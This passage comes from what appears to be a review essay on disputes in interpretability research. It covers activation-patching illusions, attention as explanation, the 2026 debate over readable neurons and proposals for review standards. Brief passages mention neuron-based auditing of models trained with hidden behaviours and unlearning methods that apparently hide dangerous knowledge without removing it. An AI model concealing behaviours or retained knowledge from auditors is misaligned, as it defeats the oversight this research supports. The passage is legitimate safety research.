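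Lan and colleagues retell this dispute as an argument for auditing interpretability research, and attribute the contradiction to inconsistent methods. That is only part of the explanation, because Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier team's networks and training task. The teams differed more in which property they looked for, and both overestimated how much their property explained. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn for this task, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered theirs. It took twenty months from the first paper to the third to show that neither team had fully explained the networks, even though the networks are tiny and mathematicians have understood permutations for well over a century.

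### An effect that the model never uses

In distributed alignment search, a successful swap along a trained direction in a model's activations seems to show that the direction carries the information in question. The dispute over patching learned directions began in November 2023, when Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the swap can instead create the effect through a pathway the model does not normally use.

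Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden neurons, with activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The network's output normally comes entirely from h₃. The activation h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Suppose the network is copying the number 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run on the number 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, which never happens when the network runs normally, so the direction only seems to carry the input.

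Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task, in which the model has to name Mary as the person John gives something to. To do this, it tracks whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. They trained one direction to carry this information among the neurons of a layer that, according to earlier circuit research, contributes little to the task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to.

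At least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's neuron activation space have no effect on the layer's output. The researchers therefore removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched only the rest. If the direction carried the information, most of the effect of patching should remain. They did the same with the direction in the residual stream.

| What they patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Predictions that changed |
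|---|---|---|
| All the layer's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The direction among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A shift of 0% means the patch changed nothing on average, and 100% means the model no longer preferred the right name. Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction among them weakened it considerably, and most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". They considered the direction in the residual stream genuine, so they did not reject the method altogether. They also used their finding to explain why the editing method ROME can change a fact in layers where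 the model does not seem to store it. An edit can open a dormant pathway in a layer whether or not the fact is stored there.

### The reply and what remained

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The team included Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, who had helped to develop distributed alignment search. The team repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got very similar results. Patching along the direction among the neurons changed 4% of predictions, and patching along the one in the residual stream changed 70%. The two teams disagreed about what these figures meant.

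Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that if a patch changes 4% of predictions, researchers have not found anything, so there is no illusion to explain. They also distrusted the other measure, because it counts a drop in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% as a shift of about 50%, although the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had preferred that measure because several parts of a model often contribute to one decision, so a part that consistently moves the model halfway towards another answer matters, even if it cannot change the answer alone.

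The reply's criticism of a second experiment was stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues studied how a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that works for one pair may only produce one particular answer. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues would have trained it on many facts and tested it on new ones.

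They also argued that the critics' test rejects directions that everybody considers genuine. In the copying network, h₃ carries the input, but when they removed the disconnected part of this direction and patched from 5 into 1, the output rose only to 1.8. The output was low because removing part of a direction shortens it, and a swap along a shortened direction transfers too little. Restoring the direction's length gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues expected this correction to strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. It does not support the critics' test either, because the supposedly illusory direction now passes too. The copying network has only one output, so both directions have the same connected part, and neither side can use this network to show that the test works or fails.

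Their more general argument, which does not depend on that example, is that a model's activations naturally vary in some ways that later parts ignore, and a useful direction has no reason to avoid this variation. They therefore saw the results as discoveries about how networks represent information, and rejected the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the copying network are somewhat arbitrary. If its three activations are described using rotated axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that does the copying. They did not think this defence worked for GPT-2, where the new axes would have to mix a layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

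The tone remained friendly, and the disagreement soon narrowed. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues thanked their opponents for comments on a draft and called their opponents' work extremely valuable. When the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), was published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, its authors included Geiger, a developer of the method. The published abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to patching directions, so Geiger had endorsed the view that careless use of the method can mislead.

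Looking back on the debate in 2026, Potts said that the structure in these examples is mathematically real. In his view, the remaining disagreement is about whether it matters, which he called a difficult philosophical question. He was inclined to say that a pathway exists even if no input could ever open it, but admitted that it might not be relevant to anything. He compared such a pathway to a person who could sing opera beautifully, but only under cosmic circumstances that can never occur.

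Experiments could still settle part of this question. Makelov and colleagues established that the pathway in GPT-2 was nearly dormant on one kind of sentence. Researchers could search for other text that might activate it. If they found some, the pathway would be an ordinary part of the model that this task does not use. If they proved that no such text exists, people who agreed on every measurement could still include different things in their explanations, depending on what they wanted to know. Someone studying why GPT-2 chose "Mary" could ignore the pathway, since it played no part in the choice, but someone studying what an attacker could do by tampering with the model's activations would have to include it.

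### Whether attention weights explain predictions

An older dispute, about attention weights, turned on the meaning of the word "explanation". Attention lets a network draw on some words in a text more than others. In the networks at issue, the program gave each word a weight α and used the weights to combine the words' representations h into a summary of the whole text:

summary = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

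Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the word "waste" has a weight of 0.8 in a film review, a reader might conclude that the network classified the review as negative because of that word. By 2019, many papers presented attention weights as explanations in this way.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, such as the effect of deleting each word, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. In their experiments, mostly with networks that read a text one word at a time, neither expectation held reliably. The weights often had only a weak relationship to the other measures, and shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. They could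 also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the network gave most weight to "waste", but it was just as sure that the review was negative when the weights emphasised uninformative words instead.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that a network learns to calculate its attention weights in training, along with everything else it does. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, which does not show that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation may be good even if another one exists.

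Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed better tests. They first gave every word the same attention weight. On some tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, the network did almost as well as before. Attention contributed little there, so changing the weights had little effect, as would be expected. On other tasks, they trained new networks to make the same predictions as the original, but with attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than adjusting the weights for one text at a time, and how far the weights could differ depended on the task.

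Finally, they gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. Only the original weights helped this model, so those weights contained information about which words were useful for the task. This does not show that they reveal how the network reached its answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim that it did. They argued that whether attention is explanation depends on the definition of explanation.

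In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg separated plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Researchers had often used "interpretable" for both. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against asking people to judge faithfulness, since people cannot see the model's reasoning and can only say whether an explanation seems sensible. In their example, a judge uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than an obviously bad one, because the judge will rely on it.

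Jacovi and Goldberg also pointed out that the argument over alternative weights assumes that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Without that assumption, different explanations for two such models don't count against the explanations. Models can reach the same prediction in different ways, just as one pupil may remember the answer to a multiplication that another works out. Jacovi and Goldberg had another reason for thinking that the search for counterexamples had become unproductive. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere, so a strict standard would reject all such explanations. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task and use.

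With plausibility and faithfulness separated, the original question no longer needed a single answer. Researchers can test whether attention weights are plausible by asking people, and whether they are faithful by experimenting on the model. The two answers may differ, and the one about faithfulness may vary between networks. Jacovi and Goldberg did not provide an agreed way to measure faithfulness. Researchers who study circuits face the same problem, and their scores still depend heavily on how they carry out an ablation.

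### What experiments can and cannot settle

The permutation dispute took place under unusually good conditions, because both sides were trying to explain how the same kind of neuron produces an answer and anyone could test the networks on every possible input. Yet no experiment showed which of the two original accounts was right. The disagreement ended because a third account explained why the evidence for each had looked convincing, solved a puzzle that neither had, and was exact enough to support a proof.

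An experiment can settle a dispute only if the rival explanations predict different results and both sides accept the measurement. Many narrower questions in these disputes meet both conditions, so wrong answers to them are likely to be discovered. For example, researchers can check whether the score of a candidate permutation depends only on how it differs from the right answer, whether a learned direction still works on new facts, and whether deleting the words with the highest attention weights changes a prediction more than deleting other words.

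Experiments cannot establish how large an effect must be to count as evidence of a mechanism. The same patch to GPT-2 produced a shift of 46.7% and changed 4.2% of the predictions, and each side emphasised the figure that suited its view of what a patch should achieve. Experiments also cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention, or establish whether "explanation" should refer to what a model does, what it could do, or what people find convincing.

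Even when people disagree about what an explanation is for, it can still be wrong for a particular purpose. If a safety team wants to predict how a chatbot will respond to its users, an explanation that relies on a pathway no prompt can activate is wrong for that purpose, even if the pathway exists. If the team wants to know what someone with access to the weights could make the chatbot do, an explanation that omits the pathway is wrong. When researchers state their purpose in advance, evidence can therefore settle part of what would otherwise be a disagreement about values.

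How a dispute ended also affects what an outsider can justifiably believe. Anyone with the weights of a permutation network can run the proof and get the same guarantee without trusting the people who wrote it. A reader of the patching dispute can rely on the measurements, because both sides got nearly the same ones, but not on the word "illusion", which the two sides never agreed to use. A reader who sees attention weights offered as an explanation has to ask whether the researchers tested that explanation on the model or only found it convincing.

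## Are single neurons readable, and how is that being decided?

Since October 2026, researchers have disagreed about whether they can read a network's individual neurons, which most of them had given up trying to do. This dispute is still open, while those over permutation networks, patching and attention have ended or gone quiet. The first evidence was largely one researcher's judgement, but within six weeks several groups had published relevant measurements.

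### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed such neurons to superposition.

A small example shows how a network could overlap more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction in a plane, with 120° between any two:

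A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer detects A from the first number, which is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is present. Replacing negative values with zero removes the error caused by B or C. If A and B occur together, the first number is only 0.5, so the method works best for features that rarely coincide. Neither number represents a single feature. A layer with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with one another much less.

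If networks do this, it is largely arbitrary which features share a neuron, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study the network. That was a central argument for training SAEs.

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation of it. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores just two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer has enough space for both features and they do not interfere, but each neuron responds to both. Finding many polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to establish superposition.

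### A second look at the evidence

Nick Cammarata helped to create the consensus. He studied InceptionV1 with Chris Olah and later started OpenAI's project on automated interpretation, which judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. On 15 October 2026, while at the AI startup Goodfire, he wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he had misread the early evidence and that most neurons are readable after all.

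One of Cammarata's examples is a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019. InceptionV1 has a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into neurons that detect dogs. They took this for superposition, assuming that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons and that later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, so it can't be a way of storing anything. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one.

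He also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Researchers could test this by showing the network V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car.

Cammarata's work on new versions of InceptionV1 is stronger evidence than his rereading of old examples. When he first studied the network, he found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which he blames on its architecture and the weak tools of the time. With later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, a test on which the two hypotheses predict different results. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network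 might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the cause, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata himself judged which neurons were legible, but he put one of the networks online, so readers can check his judgement.

### What the 90% means

From what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

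A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many recent language models calculate two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and combine them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If g is 5, the activation is about 10 when u is 2 and about −10 when u is −2. Such a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each pole has its own meaning, so 90% of poles is not the same as 90% of neurons. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs could still be unrelated.

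In a note, Cammarata explains that the figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". His example is a neuron for the Titanic, which also activates more weakly on stories of other voyages and on technologies of the period, such as steam engines. An audit also attributed some unrelated functions to it, but in many of those cases the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from relatively small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He included the 90% figure only because early reviewers wanted a rough number, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

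Cammarata argues that much of what still looks polysemantic comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses out of old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This account needs careful testing, because an imaginative person can link almost any two phrases. Researchers can test it by saving copies of the network during training and checking the order in which the uses appeared. If "do it yourself" activated the neuron before "diy" did, the explanation would be wrong. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked.

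His estimate also needs to be compared with one for random directions. In the BERT study, people saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. So a high share of readable neurons is impressive only if the same auditors, using the same methods, find far fewer readable random directions.

### What the critics disputed

The essay quickly attracted a large audience. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another the most important AI paper of the year. It also gives three sceptical reactions, each in about a sentence, so the critics' full reasoning may be better than it appears here.

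Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had earlier criticised the field's rush to SAEs, said that the post was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and wrote that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall prospects of interpretability much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

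Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how often a neuron's activations have something in common and how well a short description predicts them. Potts's remark that the essay is a hunch concerns these facts, so experiments can answer it. Nanda's complaint is partly about what "readable" means. Hilton's figure concerns how much of a model people could explain. He and Cammarata could both be right, because someone who knows every employee's job title may still not know how the company reached a decision. Nanda may be unexcited for a similar reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his team had moved away from reverse-engineering towards practical safety problems, and a list of readable neurons does not by itself solve any of those.

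Cammarata concedes part of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, presents technical results to accompany the essay. Cammarata is one of its five authors, so it was not an independent check, but it gave outsiders specific claims to test. The results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% estimate.

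This model is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An additional "shared" expert processes every token. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

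Loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5%, and a rise of 2.9%, to 2.058, lowers this to 12.8%. The baseline is the same model with nothing removed. The experiment shows that most of these neurons matter little for any given token, but not that anyone can read the remaining ones. The strongest 320 differ from token to token, so researchers cannot permanently delete the other 92.2%.

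Tigges and colleagues tested whether the neurons are readable by having AI agents experiment on them and describe them in words. Another model, acting as a judge, used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes the test easy. If a neuron responds to the Titanic, the vague description "ships" would usually be enough, because few random passages mention ships. Comparison passages about other ships would make the test harder.

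The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron, which increased the model's loss, then replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the description. They did this where the neuron is strongly active. The score compares the improvement with the largest improvement possible in the test:

recovery = (loss after ablation − loss with simulation) / (loss after ablation − best achievable loss)

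In an invented example, the loss is 2.00 with the neuron intact, 2.10 after ablation, 2.04 with the simulation and 2.02 at best. The simulation recovers 0.06 of a possible 0.08, or 75%, although it repairs only 60% of the total damage. Tigges and colleagues report a recovery of 73%. A score of 0 would mean the simulation was no better than having no neuron, so the descriptions clearly capture something the model uses. However, this result is for neurons replaced one at a time, and errors might accumulate if researchers replaced thousands at once.

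The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly, because the texts could not have been taken from the examples used to produce the descriptions. It provides little evidence about weaker activations. Tigges and colleagues place most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd, and their claims are strongest in those ranges.

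Researchers had usually called a neuron polysemantic if the texts that activated it seemed unrelated. Tigges and colleagues looked mainly at which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their definition is reasonable because two texts that look unrelated to a person may require the same computation. But a critic who counts topics and a researcher who counts modes can give different answers about the same neuron even if they agree on everything it does.

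### What a neuron adds to the output

Two weeks later, Jasmine Shone, then an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic published two posts in support of neurons. Their results are somewhat more persuasive because they come from outside Goodfire, and from a company whose researchers had done much to popularise SAEs.

A neuron in a language model affects later layers by adding a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream that all layers share. Its direct contribution can therefore change only in strength and sign. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both this contribution and the inputs that activate a neuron. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes "John"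 more likely. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Whether this makes neurons readable depends on the reader's purpose. One word is enough to describe what the "John" neuron does to the output, but predicting when it will be active requires a list of the Johns it responds to.

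They also examined two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that a representation's meaning seemed to change between layers. By moving neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They partly agree, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But they conclude that these distributed facts are still readable, because the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

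The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models given extra training. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead. These results answer part of Potts's objection, because neurons made practical tasks easier. They are weaker evidence that the neurons' labels are correct, since an intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

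### Does the result hold in other models?

Goodfire's figure for sparsity came from a single model. On 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a test of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The test capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have no experts and use all their neurons for every token.

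In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Dense family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
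| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both sides can cite these results. The falling share fits Goodfire's description of neurons as sparse, while the rising number means a full account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow. The rise may be partly due to the test, because larger models in a family usually have a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9% is smaller in absolute terms. An explanation of one behaviour may also need far fewer neurons than a model needs for nearly all its predictive ability. inneratom-ai credits earlier work by Transluce, a research organisation, with showing that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

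The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of neurons, but that excludes the shared expert. When inneratom-ai included it, the share rose to about 18%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss, which is still a small share but about one and a half times the published one.

Mixture-of-experts models raise another problem, because the router determines which tokens each expert receives. If an expert receives only tokens about cooking, its neurons will look like specialists in cooking, even if they would respond to other text too. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple grouping algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's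 model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

The post's evidence does not fully support its title. Counting the neurons a model needs does not show whether each one has a single job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

### Superposition without unreadable neurons

Even if most neurons are readable, superposition may exist elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also cites a method that breaks a model's weights into separate components and found fewer active components than there are neurons.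 If the neurons performed more functions than there are neurons, one would expect more active components than neurons, provided the method had not missed many. Linsefors presents this as her current belief, and her argument is mostly theoretical.

Some evidence still counts against neurons as the unit of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in the image classifier AlexNet gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could blame AlexNet's architecture, which is even older than InceptionV1's. The result also does not establish superposition. Principal components are perpendicular to one another and cannot outnumber the neurons, so AlexNet may have had enough room for its features, but in directions that didn't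 line up with single neurons.

A more serious difficulty concerns the connections between neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic two months before Cammarata's essay, start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic. But part of their argument applies even if researchers have perfectly readable units. All of these units communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units. Let w be the list of numbers that one unit adds to the stream, and r the weights with which a later unit reads from it. The strength of the connection is

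r · w = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + rₙwₙ

Because so many units share so few dimensions, these products cannot all be zero for unrelated pairs. A unit for Colorado may therefore have a sizeable connection to one for French verbs, even though the two are never active together. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone reading the weights like a computer program could mistake interference weights for part of a mechanism. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Even if neurons were readable, then, much of the work of explaining behaviour would remain, which is closer to Hilton's concern than to anything Goodfire has measured.

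### Tests still to come

Whether neurons seem readable could also depend on the text used to test them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people hope to use interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, and suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For example, the neuron label "requests about weapons" meets this standard if it reveals that the model has recognised a disguised request, but not if it only repeats what anyone can see in the prompt.

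inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study that will test the 90% figure, and has invited Goodfire's researchers to point out mistakes in the first part. To persuade both sides, the people or models that label the neurons would have to settle in advance how weak an activation counts and how closely two uses must be related to make one job. They would also have to label random directions without knowing which are which. Cammarata may not care much about the resulting percentage, since he thinks it matters far more why different things share a neuron than how many neurons have exactly one job.

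## Should the field adopt written standards?

The dispute over neurons depends partly on choices nobody set in advance, such as how weak an activation has to be before researchers may ignore it. A written standard could set these choices, or at least require researchers to state them. Several groups proposed standards in 2026 because they thought the field's usual ways of checking claims miss too much.

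### How researchers check claims now

Conferences send papers to a few anonymous experts for peer review. Reviewers can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results, or that somebody has already published it. But each reviewer considers only part of a paper. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) sorted the reviews of 3,900 papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, by which of 23 aspects of a paper they discussed. The average reviewer covered about five of them.

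Reviewers also seldom run a paper's code. NeurIPS asks researchers whether they have disclosed enough for others to reproduce their main results but does not require them to release code, as the completed checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows. To find out what reviewers miss, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built an AI agent that reads a report, reruns the experiments and checks whether the findings hold for new models or inputs (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026). They gave it 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

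Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many were small, such as a missing software package, but some affected the results. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, while the rerun produced 0.72. The report did not mention that the original code used only the first 20 examples. One of the human projects lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper.

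Human experts who used the same checklist found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and 51 others. When it could not run the code, or could read only the report, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and the agent recorded a failure if any of its three runs reported one, so the comparison somewhat favours the agent. The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, which helps explain why busy reviewers skip this work. Finding some of the 20 failures that only the experts caught required a broader view. In one case, the report presented a neuron's effect on a single task as an average over several.

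Companies can avoid peer review by publishing on their own websites, which lets them share unfinished ideas quickly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. For a larger project in July 2026, Anthropic invited outside critics. The project's paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), argues that the representations a model can put into words work like a "global workspace", a neuroscientific term for a small store of information that many mental processes share. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that they questioned an Anthropic researcher over several rounds and that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response. The published commentaries also include Neel Nanda's replication of some of the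 findings on a model with public weights.

That is more scrutiny than most conference papers get, but Anthropic chose the critics. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, an outside critic, called the paper's central measure unfalsifiable in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He also complained that the paper was too big for commentators to address promptly. A newsletter, *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* (2026), reports that Hoel found no clear sign of the paper's three-part division of layers in open models and contrasts this with Nanda's more positive result. Both results may be right, since Nanda repeated only some of the paper's findings, but nobody was responsible for reconciling the two.

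Critics like Hoel can respond within days on blogs and forums, sometimes with new experiments, but nobody has to reply to them. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment from a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing, recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone may have worked it out later, but a newcomer would have trouble finding the answer because such discussions are scattered over forums, social media and chat servers.

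Replication can expose mistakes in code and results that hold for only one model. Researchers occasionally replicate each other's work. For example, the company Goodfire tested Anthropic's circuit-tracing method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* (Second Look Research, 2026) describes a summer fellowship devoted to replicating AI safety research. The fellows often found that code was incomplete, unavailable or set up differently from the paper. Once they had a working version, rerunning a paper on a new model usually cost less than $5,000, but writing up the results could take longer than the engineering. Such work rarely leads to a publication, so experienced researchers have little reason to do it. Even when a replication succeeds, researchers can disagree about what the result means, as in the dispute over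 patching learned directions.

### A public record of claims

Lan and colleagues would keep peer review and add a public platform where people can review a claim at any time. Researchers could also post criticisms, failed experiments, replications and other results too small for a paper. A public profile would give them credit for this work.

The platform's users would also write guidelines. For example, someone might propose that every circuit study include a certain test, and someone else might post an experiment that reveals a flaw in it. Professional auditors could read this debate before deciding whether to require the test. Most of the guidelines Lan and colleagues suggest are already familiar: trying a method on a null baseline, reporting cases where it fails, repeating patching with different sets of prompts, and training an SAE several times to see whether the same features appear.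 They also suggest that a method should recover a known mechanism, such as one compiled with Tracr, before anyone uses it on an ordinary model.

The platform would also record what each claim depends on, down to individual graphs and experiments. In the invented case of the pharmacy chatbot, Ben's claim that a dosage circuit causes the refusals depends on his ablation experiment, which depends on a software library with a bug. With a full record, everyone following Ben's claim and the two laboratories that repeated his experiment would get a warning as soon as somebody found the bug.

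The record would not have helped anyone find the bug, and it would have worked only if Ben had thought to list the library. Lan and colleagues accept that no such record can be complete. They say software could estimate how likely a claim is to be true from the claims it depends on, but they regard these estimates as suggestions for people to check. Because researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on, each could build a separate version of the record. The platform needs many active users and has none so far.

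### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule that conferences could add to their existing checklists. It concerns identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal conclusion. Suppose a patch changes a model's answer. To conclude that the patched part normally controls the answer, a researcher has to assume that the patch did not open a pathway the model never uses. The size of the effect does not test this assumption, so Lin and Liu insist that "validation is not identification". They would require researchers to:

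- say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association
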